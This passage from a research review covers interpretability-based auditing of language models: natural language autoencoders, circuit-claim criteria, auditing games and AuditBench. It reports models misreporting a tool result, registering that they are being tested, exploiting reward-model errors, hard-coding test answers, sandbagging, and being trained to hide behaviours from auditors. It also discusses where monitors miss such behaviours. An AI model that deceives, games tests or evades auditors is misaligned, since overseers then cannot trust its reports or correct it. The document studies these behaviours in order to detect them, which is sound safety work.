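No auditors took part in the study. The flip rate gives every specification equal weight, but real auditors might mostly use the library's default settings and so agree more often than the flip rate suggests. Or they might disagree more often, since they could use defensible methods that the library doesn't include.

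Mahale calls 73.2% a lower bound because of the missing methods, but adding methods would raise the flip rate only if they tended to disagree with the existing ones. If five more analyses in the ten-analysis example all returned "early", the flip rate would fall from 0.53 to 0.42.

Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against relying on a single circuit analysis to say where GPT-2 small does IOI. It is much weaker evidence about explanations of current models or explanations at the level of an algorithm.

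### Applying the criterion to a filed explanation

Mahale proposes that a provider who files a claim based on a circuit should do the following:

1. List the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the code that turns circuits into claims.
3. Calculate the modal share and the flip rate over all the specifications.
4. Check the modal share against the chosen tolerance.
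5. Report how many specifications each option caused to fail, and break down any overall figure that might hide differences between groups, such as circuits of different sizes.

This would spare a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But the provider would write both the list of choices and the rule for claims, so it could leave out options that give unwelcome results or make the claims too vague to differ. A regulator or standards body should therefore set the list and the rule before the provider runs any analysis. It should also require each circuit to perform the task reasonably well, which would exclude circuits that do no better than guessing.

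Mahale describes the calculation as taking little compute compared with the circuit searches, but Mahale completed 1,320 searches, and most providers would otherwise need only a few. A random sample would often be enough. With 100 randomly chosen specifications that each produced a claim, the margin of error for a modal share of 0.41 is about 0.1, small enough to show that the share is well below 0.8.

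## How far an audit can match explanations automatically

Mahale's code searched for circuits and turned them into claims, but Mahale chose the behaviour, the options and the form of the claims. A fully automatic audit would also have to automate those choices, and then check whether findings at different levels of detail agree.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), an Oxford research agenda, proposes a system that would do much of this. An expert, such as a doctor, would ask about a model's behaviour, get an explanation in the terms of their field, and request a correction without knowing how the model works inside. Its eight research questions run from turning the expert's query into a testable hypothesis to editing the model and verifying the result. The agenda is a plan with proposed experiments, but other researchers have built separate versions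 of several steps.

| Step | What software can do now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a question into a hypothesis | Agents such as HyVE propose and revise hypotheses about a given component | Open questions such as "is this model hiding something?" are harder |
| Find the parts involved | Circuit searches run unaided once someone has chosen the settings | Different settings give different circuits |
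| Describe the parts in words | Language models describe features, heads and whole activations | A fluent description can be wrong |
| Check the description against the model | Agents run interventions, and MechEvalAgent reruns code | Some agents skip the interventions |
| Reconcile it with findings at other levels | Interchange interventions score a proposed match | Someone has to write the causal model first |

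The last step is the least automated. Distributed alignment search and judge models each help with part of it, but nobody seems to have built a system that can work out by itself whether a sentence about a behaviour agrees with a circuit for the same behaviour. Barez's planned *compositional concept graphs*, which would show how capabilities combine and interact, might help.

Another goal of the agenda is to make edits whose side effects the system can predict. Researchers can already switch off a group of neurons, as Arora and colleagues did with their "Dallas Texas" group. Predicting the side effects is harder because the same neurons may also contribute to other behaviours.

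Barez prefers explicit hypotheses and tests to a network that learns to translate activations directly into words. Anthropic published such a network four months after the agenda appeared.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor, so training needs no examples of correct explanations.

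In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next one, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times. The model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

Training has three stages:

1. Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from.
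2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries when given the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to go from summary to activation.
3. The verbalizer describes new activations, and training rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty helps to keep the text readable.

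The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has a mean squared error of 1 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

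The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the third. So they had roughly half their final score when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. A plausible guess can evidently score fairly well, so the score is a weak test of the details.

### What the reconstruction error can't detect

The two models could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but means nothing to a reader. In early runs without the second stage, some texts did become garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

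False claims are a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the input text, where the truth is known. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training even though the FVE rose. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

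Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for single claims were too noisy to tell true claims from false ones.

These checks cover only claims about the input. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", but there is no transcript of the model's internal reasoning to check such claims against. The verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody can trace a sentence the verbalizer writes to the part of the activation that led to it.

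An NLA also describes only what one layer encodes at one position. It can't show how the model combines information across layers or which algorithm the model follows, so matching its description to a circuit requires a second method.

### Corroboration in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, researchers matched three accounts of the same behaviour. A user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

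The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The behaviour, the descriptions and the graph therefore agree about where the number came from.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph concerns the two numbers, so it supports only the first claim, and the second seems to rest on the NLA alone. An auditor should therefore record the two claims separately.

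In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples. These examples are good corroboration because the training data exist independently of the NLA.

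Interventions gave more mixed support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description in the rhyme example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. When they replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, nothing changed.

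They also told the model that it would be rewarded for even numbers and then asked it for an odd one, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. This is better evidence than the rhyme, since adding a direction that contains "mouse" might simply make "mouse" more likely. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

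The most important use was to look for *evaluation awareness*, where a model registers that it is being tested and so may behave better than it does in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations.

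No one can directly observe whether a model recognises that it is being tested, so the researchers changed factors that should affect this recognition. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

These results are more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating percentages. If one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, the rule would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Even the descriptions of tokens next to those mentions didn't refer to a test.

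The computation NLAs require limits how much of an audit they can cover. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so using one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Training is also expensive in computation: the last stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs for the open model Gemma 3 27B.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

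Researchers can test an audit against a known answer by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking someone to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first of these *auditing games*, from 2025. In one by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model was exploiting errors in its *reward model*, the network that scores answers during training. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents.

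Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs with the game from Marks and colleagues. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases shared by reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. To win, an agent had to show that the target had learned that these were reward-model biases, not just list its odd behaviours.

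Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports against a fixed rubric. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, so agreement on those reports doesn't independently measure the grader's accuracy. The researchers had also added a clause to an earlier rubric so that evidence from the model's internals would count. This was reasonable, but the NLAs' success depends partly on this change in the criteria.

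Agents with NLAs and no access to the training data won much more often than agents with other tools (12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3%), but they still failed in most runs. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't know the original paper, so it could not have won by remembering it.

The choice of layer mattered too. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would have missed the explanation that connects the biases. When agents had access to the documents from the first stage of training, they did well by searching them, and NLAs added nothing.

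### How AuditBench scores a finding

AuditBench covers many more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to it. These combinations gave 56 models.

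The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model decides whether any of the guesses matches the actual behaviour. Each combination of model and tools gets 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
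| Having it write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The tools did not include NLAs, but *activation oracles*, which use words to answer questions about an activation, were among the more useful ones.

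Allowing ten guesses makes success easier. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without testing anything and be right about 71% of the models, more than the best tool achieved. The agents didn't have the list, but general guesses such as "it flatters users" could still be right by luck. A list of guesses written without access to the model would be a useful baseline. In a real audit, nine wrong guesses would also cause problems.

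Repeated runs often disagree. Sparse autoencoders raised the detection rate for one behaviour from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but a claim that appears in half of all analyses would still fail Mahale's filing criterion at every tolerance considered.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces the right evidence but the agent doesn't find the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't turn this relevant evidence into a hypothesis.

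### What remains untested when nobody knows the answer

In both games, the grader checks each finding against a known answer. A real audit has no known answer, and the benchmarks leave several things untested.

AuditBench's success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent is told to find it. False alarms are a real risk, since steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have. An agent might also find a genuine problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

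Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. Even among planted behaviours, success depended heavily on the training method. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group real hidden behaviours resemble.

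The correct answers in AuditBench are descriptions of behaviour. An agent can talk to a model and discover that it flatters people, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent can match a circuit to an algorithm. Benchmarks with known circuits, such as InterpBench, do test this, but on very small networks.

Low success rates also limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that finds such behaviours 22% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance is still 44%:

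$$\frac{0.5\times0.78}{0.5\times0.78+0.5}\approx0.44$$

With a success rate of 58%, it would be 30%. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making the same point about interpretability. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

An auditor could estimate the agent's success rate on the model being audited by planting behaviours in some copies of the model, leaving other copies unchanged, and not telling the agent which are which. This would also show whether the agent reports more problems in the altered copies than in the unchanged ones. It would not show how closely the planted behaviours resemble real ones.

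### How much detail an audit needs

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months and studying models "at different levels of abstraction".

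Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic also has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, and often needs to know what the model was "thinking" or what in the context influenced it. Finding this out doesn't require a full list of components.

Some of the team's newer tools suit this purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses a single linear map per layer, so it should take much less compute to run than an NLA. In what they call preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

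Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that partial understanding is often enough. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, but it had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and had only a very incomplete idea of how the model worked.

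This was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable. It is weaker evidence that 8% is the rate in ordinary use, because subtracting the direction may have had other effects. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. An auditor would need a more detailed explanation to report the 8% as a property of the model than to reject the test.

Nanda and colleagues also object to judging methods by reconstruction error. They spent much of 2024 improving the scores of sparse autoencoders but couldn't say what a lower error meant for any practical task. The same objection applies to an NLA with an FVE of 0.7. They recommend testing explanations on tasks with clear results, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

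Nanda and colleagues doubt that complete reverse-engineering is feasible. Models store many features in overlapping directions, and when a researcher disables one part, others can take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Current models also act over many steps and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. Still, they call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't want everyone to stop working on it.

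The case for full understanding is strongest when an auditor has to rule something out. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. A partial explanation can be correct about the part it covers and still miss a backdoor elsewhere in the network.

Another objection is that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and cites NLAs as failing both practically and as a source of understanding, because nobody can trace their explanations to a part of the activation and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it reports. The criticism about understanding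 is fair, but the practical one is too harsh, since NLAs helped agents win a game that agents using the other tools rarely won.

The two sides disagree partly about which claims an audit should make. An auditor needs a specific explanation, an independent check and preferably an intervention to show that a model cheated because of faulty training data, and partial methods can already supply these in some cases. Certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour would require an explanation of everything the model might do, which neither approach can provide for a current model.
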